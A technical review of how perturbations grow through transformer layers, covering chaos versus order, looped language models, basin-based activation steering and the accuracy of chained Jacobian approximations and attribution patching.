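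Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where the output changed quickly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones also lay in areas where the output changed slowly, but two of them usually shared the same area, with no barrier between them. A random real pair had a higher barrier than a random artificial pair in 94 to more than 99 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

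Finlayson and colleagues also followed artificial activations through the layers. These often became shorter at first, while real ones became longer, but after several layers both grew at similar rates. The researchers interpret this as the model moving artificial activations into more natural regions. The experiment shows a drift towards normal behaviour, but it cannot show error correction in the strict sense of restoring what a damaged vector originally represented, because a vector drawn at random never represented anything.

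In their most direct test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, the best strength should move it to the slowest point of the target basin. On texts from a source they had not used for tuning, the best fixed strength left 8.2 percent of the next tokens non-Chinese. Choosing the strength for each token by its basin lowered this to 6.6 percent, while an ideal choice would have given 3.9 percent. Though modest, the improvement supports the basin explanation because the method sets the strength using only the shape of the basins.

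After a single token's activation was moved into the basin associated with refusals, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?", and the later tokens of its reply also fell into that basin.

### How a model can amplify tiny errors and ignore large ones

A gain of a million at the rounding scale is compatible with a plateau that survives a change of two-thirds of a vector's length. The gain is the ratio of the output change to the input change, while the plateau describes how much the output changes compared with how much it could change. For example, a model might have a rounding error of 10⁻⁴ in its output, a gain of 5 on the plateau, and a boundary at a distance of 20 where the output jumps by 400. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰ changes the output by 10⁻⁴, which is an apparent gain of a million but too small a change to notice. A perturbation of length 10 changes the output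 by 50, which looks almost flat on a graph that runs to 500, even though the perturbation has grown fivefold.

A perturbation can therefore still grow on a plateau. The curves of Janiak and colleagues show distance as a share of its final value, and in the basins of Finlayson and colleagues the response rises slowly only compared with the surrounding regions. To show that a model removes errors, researchers would have to find a gain below 1 on the plateau, or at least a gain smaller than the growth of the residual stream.

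The response also depends on the direction of the change. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, a perturbation of length 38 in a uniformly random direction typically has a component of only about 1.4 along any particular direction. If most of the amplification happens along a few directions, a long random perturbation can have little effect while a much shorter one along a sensitive direction has a large effect.

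The response also depends on where the activation is. Near a boundary between regions, a small change can switch the output. Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern in small classifiers, which are most sensitive near the border between two classes. A Jacobian computed at a real activation gives the slope of the plateau there, but not the distance to the nearest boundary.

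## Are trained language models ordered, chaotic or marginal?

The published answers conflict, but the studies observe different processes, and not all of them measure how perturbations grow across the layers of a single run. Li and colleagues conclude that large language models are chaotic systems, and Jaca and colleagues report signs of chaos in the texts a model generates. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) find that the most accurate of their attention models are close to marginal. Some language models that run the same layers repeatedly settle into a steady state, as an ordered system does.

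### Chaos inferred from single layers

Li and colleagues define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent, the finite-time exponent between any two layers for one chosen direction of perturbation. Their experiment measured less than the definition describes. They gave the 40-layer Qwen model the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed one entry of one token's vector at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, either by 0.01 or by 1 percent of its value. They labelled each entry of the next layer's output divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation, and convergent otherwise. Entries mostly converged in the shallow layers, while divergence was pronounced in the deep ones.

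A divergent entry shows that the perturbation grew, because the length of the whole difference is at least the size of its largest entry, but a convergent entry doesn't show that the perturbation shrank. The model's vectors have 5,120 entries, so a perturbation could become 70 times as long in one layer and, if it spread evenly, nearly every entry would still count as convergent. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that shallow layers shrink perturbations.

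Rounding might also explain some of the divergence in deep layers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 10 are about 0.06 apart, so a change of 0.01 can either vanish or appear to grow sixfold. The residual stream's entries get larger with depth, which makes the rounding coarser. Even without rounding, growth over one layer does not establish a growth rate across many layers, because the next layer may shrink the same perturbation.

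In another test, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5 percent of the activations in every layer to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent, which they interpret as sensitivity to initial conditions. If the activations follow a normal distribution, this changes each vector by only about 0.8 percent of its length, so the model seems fragile. But because the change was made at every layer, the errors could have accumulated even if no layer amplified them.

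### Chaos inferred from diverging texts

Farid distinguishes three "clocks" in a language model: the layers of one run, the steps of training, and the tokens of a generated text. Jaca and colleagues base their case for chaos mainly on the token clock. In their experiment, two runs that start from slightly different prompt vectors usually produce the same tokens for a while and then diverge abruptly.

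One study fitted an exponential to the growing distance between the runs, but the fit was generally poor, and the exponent was negative for as long as the tokens agreed. The study therefore also counted the tokens until the runs first differed and treated a low count as a sign of strong chaos.

However, a perturbation can change the top token after a short wait even if it doesn't grow. Suppose the gap between the two highest token scores is below 0.1 at one step in 50, and small gaps of all sizes are equally common. A perturbation that always shifts the gap by 0.01 can then swap the top two tokens at up to one step in 500. If the shift is only 0.001, the wait becomes ten times as long. If the perturbation instead grew by 1 percent per token, making it ten times smaller would delay the swap by only about 230 tokens.

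Researchers could therefore distinguish the two cases by varying the perturbation size over several orders of magnitude. Jaca and colleagues mostly used perturbations with lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005, too narrow a range for this test. These lengths are also no larger than the rounding floor the team found in the same model, so rounding may have affected when the texts separated.

Once one token differs, the inputs to the next step differ by a whole token vector. The rapid separation that follows is a response to this large change, so it provides little evidence about how small changes grow.

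Another of their experiments shows how much the outcome depends on feedback. They let each token attend only to a window of the most recent tokens and varied the window's size. With a window of one token, the perturbation could not spread, and the texts never diverged. With slightly larger windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows, the perturbed prompt left the window before any token changed, and the texts stayed identical. With large windows, they diverged again, but later. This is good evidence that attention carries the perturbation from token to token. But the weights were the same throughout, so divergence between two texts doesn't reliably indicate how strongly the layers amplify a perturbation.

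Generation without discrete choices would allow a cleaner measurement. In continuous feedback, as Farid describes it, the model's next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) derives a bound on the gain of one such step:

gain ≤ d²L / (4T)

The sampling temperature T controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. If T is above d²L/4, where d is the largest distance between two token embeddings and L is the network's largest gain, every step brings nearby states closer together, and chaos is impossible. At lower temperatures chaos is possible but not guaranteed. Farid reports that continuous feedback can produce chaos with positive finite-time exponents, depending on the temperature, so the same layers can be part of a chaotic system or a contracting one. Farid notes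 that nobody has measured the exponent for ordinary generation.

### What the labels can mean for one pass through the layers

The theory of random networks defines the three regimes by what happens to a perturbation as depth increases. Researchers can always draw a deeper random network from the same distribution, but a trained model has no deeper version, because training a deeper model produces different weights in every layer.

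The closest equivalent would be a family of models trained in the same way at many depths. The family would be chaotic if the total gain grew exponentially with the number of layers, and marginal if it grew as a power of that number or levelled off. Farid measured two Pythia models of different depths and found similar total gains, which hints at levelling off, but the models also differ in width.

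The textbook definition of chaos also requires bounded motion, which pre-LayerNorm does not guarantee. If every layer multiplied the residual stream by 1.1, perturbations would grow exponentially, but the angle between the streams of two runs would never change. Measuring perturbations by angle, or relative to the stream's length, avoids mistaking this uniform growth for chaos.

The concept of an attractor is harder to apply to a forward pass. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach in the long run, but a forward pass ends at the last layer. Li and colleagues conjecture that early layers approach fixed points and deeper ones approach strange attractors, the fractal sets on which chaotic systems move. Jaca and colleagues report fractal structure, but they find it in the sequence of last-layer vectors across generated tokens, not across layers.

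Farid compared fifteen concepts from dynamics with the literature on language models. For dynamics across layers, Farid found no studies of periodic orbits, period doubling or phase transitions, and the evidence listed for a transition between order and chaos comes from networks at initialisation.

### How the verdict changes with the criterion

Suppose a 32-layer stack makes the most stretched perturbation 100 times as long, an average perturbation 8 times as long, and the stream itself 20 times as long. The growth exponent per layer is then 0.14 for the most stretched perturbation and 0.065 for the average one. Relative to the stream, the exponents are 0.05 and −0.03. If a positive exponent means chaos and a negative one means order, the stack is chaotic by the first three exponents and ordered by the fourth.

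The table shows what is known for each criterion in pre-LayerNorm transformers. The relative figures for the most stretched direction are estimates from published data.

| Criterion | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Most stretched direction | 220-fold growth in Pythia-160M | About 1,050-fold growth in Pythia-160M |
| Most stretched direction, relative to the stream | 7- to 8-fold growth in two Pythia models | 1.5- to 10-fold growth in the same models |
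| Average over all directions | Growth by a power of depth | Not measured; a few directions rise, level off and fall |
| Average over all directions, relative to the stream | Constant or slowly shrinking | Not measured; tests with random noise conflict |
| Most stretched direction, as models get deeper | Not measured beyond two depths | Not measured beyond two depths |

For random weights, theory predicts how the average gain changes with depth, and the result is marginal. No other evidence supports any of the three labels. The other figures are gains of particular models, and a gain measured at one depth fits an exponential and a power law equally well. The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out that trained language models are chaotic across their layers. Measuring the average gain of trained models at several depths would fill the most important gap.

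### One attention layer, applied many times

Most of these difficulties disappear when a network applies the same layer again and again, because the rule never changes and the number of steps has no limit. Tomihari and Karakida studied networks of this kind, with the update

X(t+1) = RMSNorm( X(t) + η (C + Attention(X(t))) )

X holds the token vectors, C is the input, which the network adds at every step, and η is the step size. The networks were trained to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 steps. Varying the step size, the scale of the input and the size of some weights gave a range of exponents. Only networks with exponents near zero were highly accurate, and the largest exponent among them was about 0.1. At that rate, a perturbation grows to about five times its original length in 16 steps.

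They also trained a language model of this type with 96 million weights. Its largest exponent was 0.196 ± 0.016, so a small perturbation grows 23-fold in 16 steps. Its validation loss was 5.67, compared with 5.58 for GPT-2 trained on the same small dataset.

The evidence linking accuracy to marginality is weaker than it looks. Tomihari and Karakida trained some networks in the comparison, those without normalisation and those with symmetric weights, for only one pass through the data because longer training was unstable. The low accuracy of these networks may reflect the short training rather than their exponents. They also computed the exponents from a single, randomly chosen puzzle.

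An exponent measured over 16 steps could reflect growth that later stops. To check whether the sensitivity lasts, Tomihari and Karakida let a network run for 128 steps, added a small random perturbation, and followed the perturbed and unperturbed runs for up to 10,000 more steps. The distance between the two runs grew exponentially. Since the normalisation also keeps the vectors within bounds, this network comes much closer to textbook chaos than an ordinary transformer can. Strictly speaking, it is weakly chaotic and not marginal, and they place it near the critical point on the chaotic side.

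It is doubtful whether this applies to ordinary language models. The networks studied have no MLPs, no information about token order and no rule that restricts attention to earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer also doesn't repeat layers, so the growth from a small positive exponent has far less opportunity to compound.

### Looped language models

Looped language models, which are closer to practice, run a group of transformer layers several times with the same weights. Some can run more loops at test time than in training. If the state settles at a fixed point, where another loop leaves it unchanged, the Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

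An exponent measured over only a few loops can still make an ordered system look chaotic. For the earlier example matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), the finite-time exponent for the most stretched direction is +0.40 after 4 loops, but it falls to −0.33 after 16 and approaches −0.69 as the number of loops grows.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a drawback of order in loops that receive the prompt only as their starting state. With a spectral radius below 1, the effect of the starting state fades, and the effect of the prompt fades with it. With a radius above 1, the loop practically never reaches the fixed point. At exactly 1, any convergence is slower than exponential. Many looped models avoid this problem with input injection, feeding the prompt's vectors into every pass of the loop so that the fixed point depends on the prompt.

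Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. Three of them, Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, use input injection and converged quickly. Each layer settled at its own fixed point, so the state moved through the same cycle in every loop. Quick convergence implies a negative exponent, and so an ordered system, for the great majority of tokens.

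The remaining model, Ouro, has no input injection, and its state kept drifting. This drift is not evidence of chaos, because a loop that adds the same vector at every step also drifts forever, yet two nearby runs stay exactly as far apart as they started.

Blayney and colleagues explain part of the stabilising effect with the equation

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

where e is the injected input, R contains the nonlinear part of the layers, and the matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over directly. Without injection, A is the identity and its spectral radius is exactly 1. In three ordinary models converted into looped ones, the radius of A was between 0.45 and 0.52. *Parcae* (2026) reports that training runs diverged when this radius reached 1 or more and converged when it stayed below 1.

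The radius of A alone does not determine whether a perturbation grows, because R also responds to it. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the full Jacobian generally has a larger radius than A. If A multiplies a perturbation by 0.5 and R's response adds another 0.6 of its original size in the same direction, the perturbation grows by 10 percent per loop.

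In a controlled test, Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number between 0.25 and 1 in a model with 140 million weights. They trained each version with 8 loops on average and 16 at most. When the number was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the depths used in training, but both remained stable when it was 0.25.

A stable loop can still give wrong answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026) trained a single transformer block to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran it for more. With pre-LayerNorm, accuracy lasted for a few extra loops and then collapsed as the state grew. With post-LayerNorm, the state stayed bounded but settled at values that gave poor answers.

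As a remedy, Yang and colleagues penalise a large spectral radius during training and vary the number of loops. After 8 loops, Ouro's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was 20.47 percent below its peak, while their version's was 8.26 percent below its own, higher peak. Varying the loop count may account for some of this improvement.

A trained model can give useful answers without settling to a fixed point. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* describes one that does so after a fixed number of loops. An ordinary transformer also stops after a fixed number of layers, so how much it amplifies or shrinks a perturbation over those layers matters more in practice than whether it would be ordered, chaotic or marginal in the long run.

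## How far can layer-by-layer linear approximations be chained?

Multiplying the Jacobians of consecutive layers gives a linear approximation of the whole stack, called a composed linearization. If all the Jacobians are computed on the same forward pass, multiplying them adds no error of its own. But when the perturbation has a finite size, each layer's output differs slightly from its linear approximation, and later layers pass that error on.

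### How the error builds up

Let d(k) be the actual difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs before layer k, and let A_k be that layer's Jacobian. Then

d(k+1) = A_k d(k) + r_k

where the remainder r_k is whatever the Jacobian misses. For a smooth layer, the length of the remainder is at most (M/2)|d(k)|². M is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes as the stream vector moves, so a layer with a small M is nearly linear.

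The composed linearization leaves out all the remainders. Its error e(k) starts at zero and obeys

e(k+1) = A_k e(k) + r_k

Each layer therefore adds a new error and also stretches, shrinks or turns the old one. The two-layer example from the first section shows both effects. The first layer adds a²/2 to the second entry, so M is 1, and a perturbation of 0.1 leaves a remainder of 0.005, which is 3.5 percent of the predicted difference after layer 1. The second layer is exactly linear, but it stretches the remainder by a factor of 1.41 and shrinks the perturbation by the same factor, so the error rises to 7 percent.

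A simple formula follows if every layer multiplies both the perturbation and the old error by the same gain g. A perturbation that starts with length d0 reaches layer k with length of about g^k d0, so the remainder there is at most (M/2) g^(2k) d0². The remaining n − k − 1 layers multiply it by g^(n−k−1). Adding up the contributions of all n layers and dividing by the perturbation's final length, gⁿ d0, gives

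relative error ≤ M d0 (gⁿ − 1) / (2g(g − 1))

At g = 1 this becomes M d0 n/2. The formula holds to leading order because it uses the perturbation's predicted length at each layer instead of its actual length. In effect, each layer adds a relative error of M/(2g) times the perturbation's current length.

### How the validity radius depends on depth

The validity radius is the largest perturbation for which the error stays within a chosen tolerance τ. Solving the formula for d0 gives

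d0 = 2τ g(g − 1) / (M(gⁿ − 1))

The table shows the radius for M = 1 and a tolerance of 10 percent.

| Layers | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.0063 | 0.0011 |
| 128 | 0.018 | 0.0016 | 0.0000001 |

With a gain above 1, the radius shrinks exponentially with depth. Most of the error then arises in the last few layers, where the perturbation is longest, and the condition effectively limits its final length to about 0.02. With a gain of exactly 1, every layer contributes equally to the error and the radius shrinks as 1/n. With a gain below 1, the radius never falls below 2τg(1 − g)/M, or 0.018 here, because the perturbation soon becomes too short to cause much more error.

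The table's unit of length is arbitrary. If M is 0.01 instead of 1, every radius is 100 times as large, so applying the formula to an actual model requires measuring how nonlinear its layers are. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measures this for single layers by adding multiples of an activation vector to a layer's input and comparing the result with the prediction of the layer's Jacobian. For multiples up to about a tenth, the error was around 5 percent across 46 randomly chosen Jacobians. If each of 32 layers with a gain of 1 added an error of 5 percent, the total could reach 160 percent, and the perturbation would have to be 16 times smaller to bring the total down to 10 percent.

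### When the formula is too strict or too lenient

The formula becomes far too strict if g stands for each layer's top gain. In the trained Pythia-160M, the product of the 12 layers' top gains corresponds to a gain of 13.9 per layer. With M = 1, this gives a validity radius below 10⁻¹². But the directions that each layer stretches most do not line up, and the stack's actual top gain corresponds to only 1.79 per layer. Using this value raises the radius to about 0.0003. Most perturbations and remainders grow even less.

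The remainders of different layers may also point in different directions. If they are perpendicular to one another at the output, their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the total grows as the square root of n. For 32 layers with a gain of 1, this increases the radius from 0.0063 to 0.035.

The formula can also be too lenient, because the errors a perturbation causes may grow faster than the perturbation itself. Suppose a perturbation has a gain of 1, and the linear approximation in an early layer leaves a remainder a thousandth as long as the perturbation. If later layers stretch this remainder 600-fold, which is about the top gain of Llama 3.1 8B for the prompt about France, the final error is 60 percent of the perturbation's length. Linear approximation can therefore be inaccurate even in a direction with low gain.

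Pre-LayerNorm changes the calculation because M depends on the length of the stream vector. Doubling that length halves a sub-layer's response to a perturbation and divides the sub-layer's M by four. Suppose the stream grows by 10 percent per layer. Later sub-layers must write longer updates to sustain this growth, which partly offsets the drop in M, so M falls by a factor of about 1.1 per layer. A perturbation that also grows by 10 percent per layer then has a radius of 0.0069 over 32 layers, close to the value for a gain of 1 in the table. The perturbation's growth relative to the stream therefore limits how far the approximations can be chained.

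All these estimates hold only if M stays moderate along the perturbation's whole path, so they fail if the perturbation crosses the boundary of a stable region.

### Using one input's Jacobians for another

Calculating new Jacobians for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so some methods reuse one set or an average, which adds another kind of error. If the matrix for a layer is off by E_k, the recurrence gains a term E_k d(k). This term is proportional to the perturbation, so making the perturbation smaller doesn't reduce the relative error it causes. With a gain of 1 and matrices that are each off by 1 percent, the relative error after 32 layers can reach 37 percent.

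How similar the Jacobians are across inputs therefore matters. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 last-token Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each pair, they compared the few output directions with the largest gains, weighting larger gains more heavily. A score of 1 means that these directions and their relative gains match. For prompts on arbitrary subjects, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, they were around 0.5 in the middle layers.

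These scores do not justify reusing Jacobians over many layers. If the scores were cosines between two equally long response vectors, the difference between the vectors would be 63 percent of their length at a score of 0.8 and 100 percent at 0.5.

The score also doesn't measure which inputs produce the leading outputs. Suppose one Jacobian maps a perturbation along direction a to a response along u, and another maps a perturbation along b, perpendicular to a, to the same response. They score 1 because they have the same leading output direction, but the predicted response to a perturbation along a is large for the first and zero for the second.

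Skifstad and colleagues also tested how linearization error accumulates across layers, using a bound of the same form as the one above. A controller measured the deviation at every layer and corrected part of it, so the experiment does not test chaining without correction. If each layer has a gain of 1.1 and the correction subtracts 0.3 times the deviation, the net gain is 0.8. An early error then shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size in 32 layers, whereas without correction it would grow. The bound held in all ten runs they plotted, but they had estimated each layer's curvature from the largest value in sampled runs of the same kind.

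### Matrices that reproduce the output exactly

A matrix can reproduce a model's output almost perfectly and still predict poorly how that output changes when the input changes. Golden computed such matrices by holding parts of the model fixed. The method works because most of a transformer's nonlinear parts multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. With these factors fixed, every remaining step is linear. Multiplying the resulting "detached" Jacobian by the input gives the output with a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit numbers and about one part in a thousand in 16-bit numbers.

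The SiLU function illustrates the difference between a detached and an ordinary derivative. At x = 2, it multiplies its input by 0.881 and returns 1.762. The detached derivative is 0.881 because it treats this factor as constant, while the ordinary derivative is 1.091 because it includes the factor's increase with x.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Detached prediction | Ordinary prediction |
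|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| From 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −1.762 | −2.182 |

The detached slope is 19 percent too low for the small change. With RMSNorm, making a vector 10 percent longer without changing its direction leaves the output the same, but the detached matrix predicts a 10 percent increase. Golden states that the match is near-exact only at the input for which the matrix was computed, not in its neighbourhood.

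Reproducing a model's output exactly for one input is weak evidence that the model is close to linear. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix y xᵀ/|x|² maps x to y exactly, however nonlinear the function between them is. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's weights, but the exact match does not show how well they approximate the model on other inputs.

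Freezing factors can nevertheless help when the change is large. In the second row of the table, the detached slope is exact because it is the slope of the straight line from the current point to zero. This may explain the success of the R-lens, the modified Jacobian lens in *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*. For ordinary dense models, the R-lens freezes the normalisation factor and part of each MLP's activation function, and splits the derivative of a gated product evenly between the two branches. It leaves attention unchanged.

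For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the ordinary lens showed it only at layer 14. For the smallest models, however, the R-lens's readouts were no better than the ordinary lens's. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept like "Japan" reduced accuracy more than removing the ordinary lens's direction. These removals, tested on 30 questions, show that the R-lens finds important directions, but not that it predicts the size of a response. They are also large changes, for which a frozen matrix could well be the better guide.

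*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP, a backward-pass method for assigning importance, with the actual effect of removing items one at a time. Treating the attention weights as constants, by leaving the softmax out of the backward pass, significantly improved the agreement between the two, particularly in middle and late layers.

### Attribution patching against real interventions

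The most direct evidence on chained linear approximations comes from attribution patching, a method for finding the components that matter for a particular behaviour. It approximates activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt and measures the change in a score, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Activation patching is slower because it needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching instead estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the score, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The gradient is computed through every later layer, so each estimate combines the linear approximations of those layers into one number.

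In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real interventions in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the name-swap task, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something, and the contrasting prompt swaps their names. In the factual task, the contrasting prompt replaces one token with a random one.

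| Model | Layers | Name swap | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 18% | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 17% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 15% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | not reported | 61% |

The task affects the error much more than the number of layers does, and the error does not rise steadily with more layers. In every model with results for both tasks, the error is larger on the factual task. A random token may change the activations more than another name does, which would fit the formula, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

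Errors of this size can change which components seem important. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by its real effect but twenty-seventh by its estimated effect.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They measured how sharply the final score curves as the activation changes, and found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated, and correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent. We would expect later layers to contribute error given the recurrence, since the remainders arise all along the chain.

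Adding the second-order term of the whole downstream network lowered the error for name swaps in Llama 3.1 8B from 20 to 8 percent. Splitting the change into five steps, each with its own correction, lowered it to 4 percent. In Pythia-410M, the single correction raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, a sign that the change was too large for the approximation. Using five steps lowered it to 18 percent.

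Steps that are too long can't account for all of the remaining error. Adding up the gradient's predictions over ever smaller steps must eventually give the exact effect, but for name swaps in Pythia-410M, the error was about 17 percent with 10 steps and about 18 percent with 35. Either the score jumps within a very short stretch of the path, or the estimated and real effects differ for a reason other than linearization. The table may therefore somewhat overstate the error from linearization.

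### Errors that do not average out

Researchers often average attribution scores over many prompts, but this removes the error only if its sign is random. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the sign is not random. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, and each component tends to have a similar error on other prompts for the same task. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error.

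A perturbation and its opposite leave the same second-order remainder, because squaring removes the sign. If a component's activation shifts by +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, the linear effects cancel, but the remainders add up.

Because the errors are systematic, a few real interventions can correct many estimates. On each prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of a sample of MLP neurons exactly, then shifted the estimates for the other neurons by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. Corrections learned from other prompts reduced the error of attention-head estimates by 75 to 79 percent for effects averaged over many factual prompts.

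Normalisation is a likely source of the error, since it removes the part of a perturbation that points along the stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models until they worked without LayerNorm. They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small, using 480 name-swap prompts. Attribution patching was no more accurate without LayerNorm than with it. At least in this model and task, the nonlinearity that limits its accuracy must therefore be mostly in the attention weights or the MLPs.

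### Does accuracy fall with the number of layers?

In published measurements, the error of the linear estimate does not simply grow as patches get closer to the input, as it would if every layer their effects pass through contributed equally. For name swaps in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang plotted a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by that of the linear estimate. Among the attention heads with large effects, the score was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that perform the task. Higher scores suggest larger errors, but the score is only a moderately good guide, with a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual error.

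*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found the opposite of the expected trend in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. For most kinds of perturbation, attribution patching estimated the real effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones. Overall, estimated and real effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). For one kind of perturbation, the estimate had the wrong sign.

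One reason for these mixed results is that patching experiments do not hold the size of the change constant. The difference between two prompts' activations can be much larger in late layers, where the residual stream has a larger norm. For example, the difference might have norm 1 with 30 layers remaining and norm 20 with 2 remaining. With a gain of 1 and the same M, the formula gives a relative error of 15M for the early patch and 20M for the late one, even though the late patch's effect passes through far fewer layers. These experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of chaining more layers from the effect of making larger changes.

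### Jacobian-based readouts

The Jacobian lens uses a linear approximation well outside its validity radius, because it multiplies the whole residual stream vector, not a small change to it, by a Jacobian averaged over many texts. Local accuracy therefore cannot explain why the lens works.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, propose that the average Jacobian approximates the best linear fit from intermediate vectors to final ones. The two are identical if the intermediate vectors follow a normal distribution. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x is standard normal, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3, but the line leaves 40 percent of the output's variance unexplained. If x is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and fits perfectly.

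The second case is a serious concern for language models. Ostrow and colleagues object to the normality assumption because a few entries of real activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They treat the average gain of a direction as the product of three numbers: its typical gain in a single text, the consistency of its effect across later tokens, and the consistency across texts. If these are 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the average gain is only 1.

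In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues estimated the error of the best linear fit and the gap between that fit and the average Jacobian. Both fell as the source layer approached the output. Their combined error is harder to interpret because it adds a squared distance between vectors to a squared difference between matrices, and these have different units.

Results with the lens itself also suggest that fewer layers are easier to replace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the readouts from roughly the first third of the model as noisy and largely uninterpretable. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, reads it at two-thirds of the model's depth. Its models have 40 to 64 layers, so the matrix replaces only 13 to 22 of them. The noise in early layers might come from linearization error, or those layers might contain little that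 can be put into words. The R-lens results count against the second explanation, since a different backward pass recovers relevant words from the same vectors.

### Linear replacement models

Some methods replace part of a model with a linear map and then study the map. A linear relational embedding does this for one type of fact, such as the capital of a country. It uses an average of several Jacobians to approximate the path from the subject's vector in a middle layer to the answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) tested different starting layers for 28 relations. Layer 17, about halfway through the network, worked best for 15 of them, and the best layers for the others ranged from 5 to 23. The latest layer was not always best, even though starting there replaces the fewest layers, possibly because the model has by then already used the subject's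 vector to look up the answer.

Other replacement models freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors of a recorded run. Like detached Jacobians, they can match that run closely, but they leave out how the frozen quantities would change in a real intervention. Freezing even a single normalisation can cause a large error. Baroni and colleagues examined direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct contribution to a token's score while holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed. They compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the component's output just before that normalisation. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the estimates were off by an average of 49 percent of the average effect, compared with zero in the version without LayerNorm.

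Even if several layers can each be replaced by a linear function, replacing them all at once may not work. In the 32-layer model that Muhtar and colleagues trained, 14 layers could each be replaced this way with little effect on the loss. But they replaced only one layer at a time, so the later layers were unchanged and could respond to any error as usual. If all 14 were linear at once, each one after the first would receive inputs already distorted by the earlier replacements.

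### A test on an actual model

A direct test would hold the size of the perturbation fixed and vary only the number of layers. It needs an open model and software that computes gradients:

1. Run the model on a prompt in 32-bit numbers and save the stream vectors after every block.
2. Choose a starting block and a direction v of length 1. Good choices are a random direction, the difference between two real activations and the direction that the stack stretches most.
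3. Compute the predicted response Jv after each later block.
4. Add εv to the stream, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 30 percent of the stream vector's length. Run the remaining blocks and save the actual difference d after each one. Repeat with −εv.
5. For every size and every number of blocks, compute the relative error |d − εJv| / |d|.

The third step needs only Jacobian-vector products, not the full matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* describes computing each product by taking the gradient of u·f(x) with respect to x, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the result with respect to u. This requires the standard attention code, because the faster fused versions don't support second derivatives.

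For a chain of n blocks, the validity radius is the largest ε below which the error stays under a chosen threshold, such as 10 percent. Plotting the radius against n shows how quickly it shrinks. If the plot is a falling straight line when only the radius axis is logarithmic, the radius shrinks exponentially. If it is a straight line with a slope of −1 when both axes are logarithmic, the radius shrinks as 1/n. If the radius levels off, the later blocks add little error.

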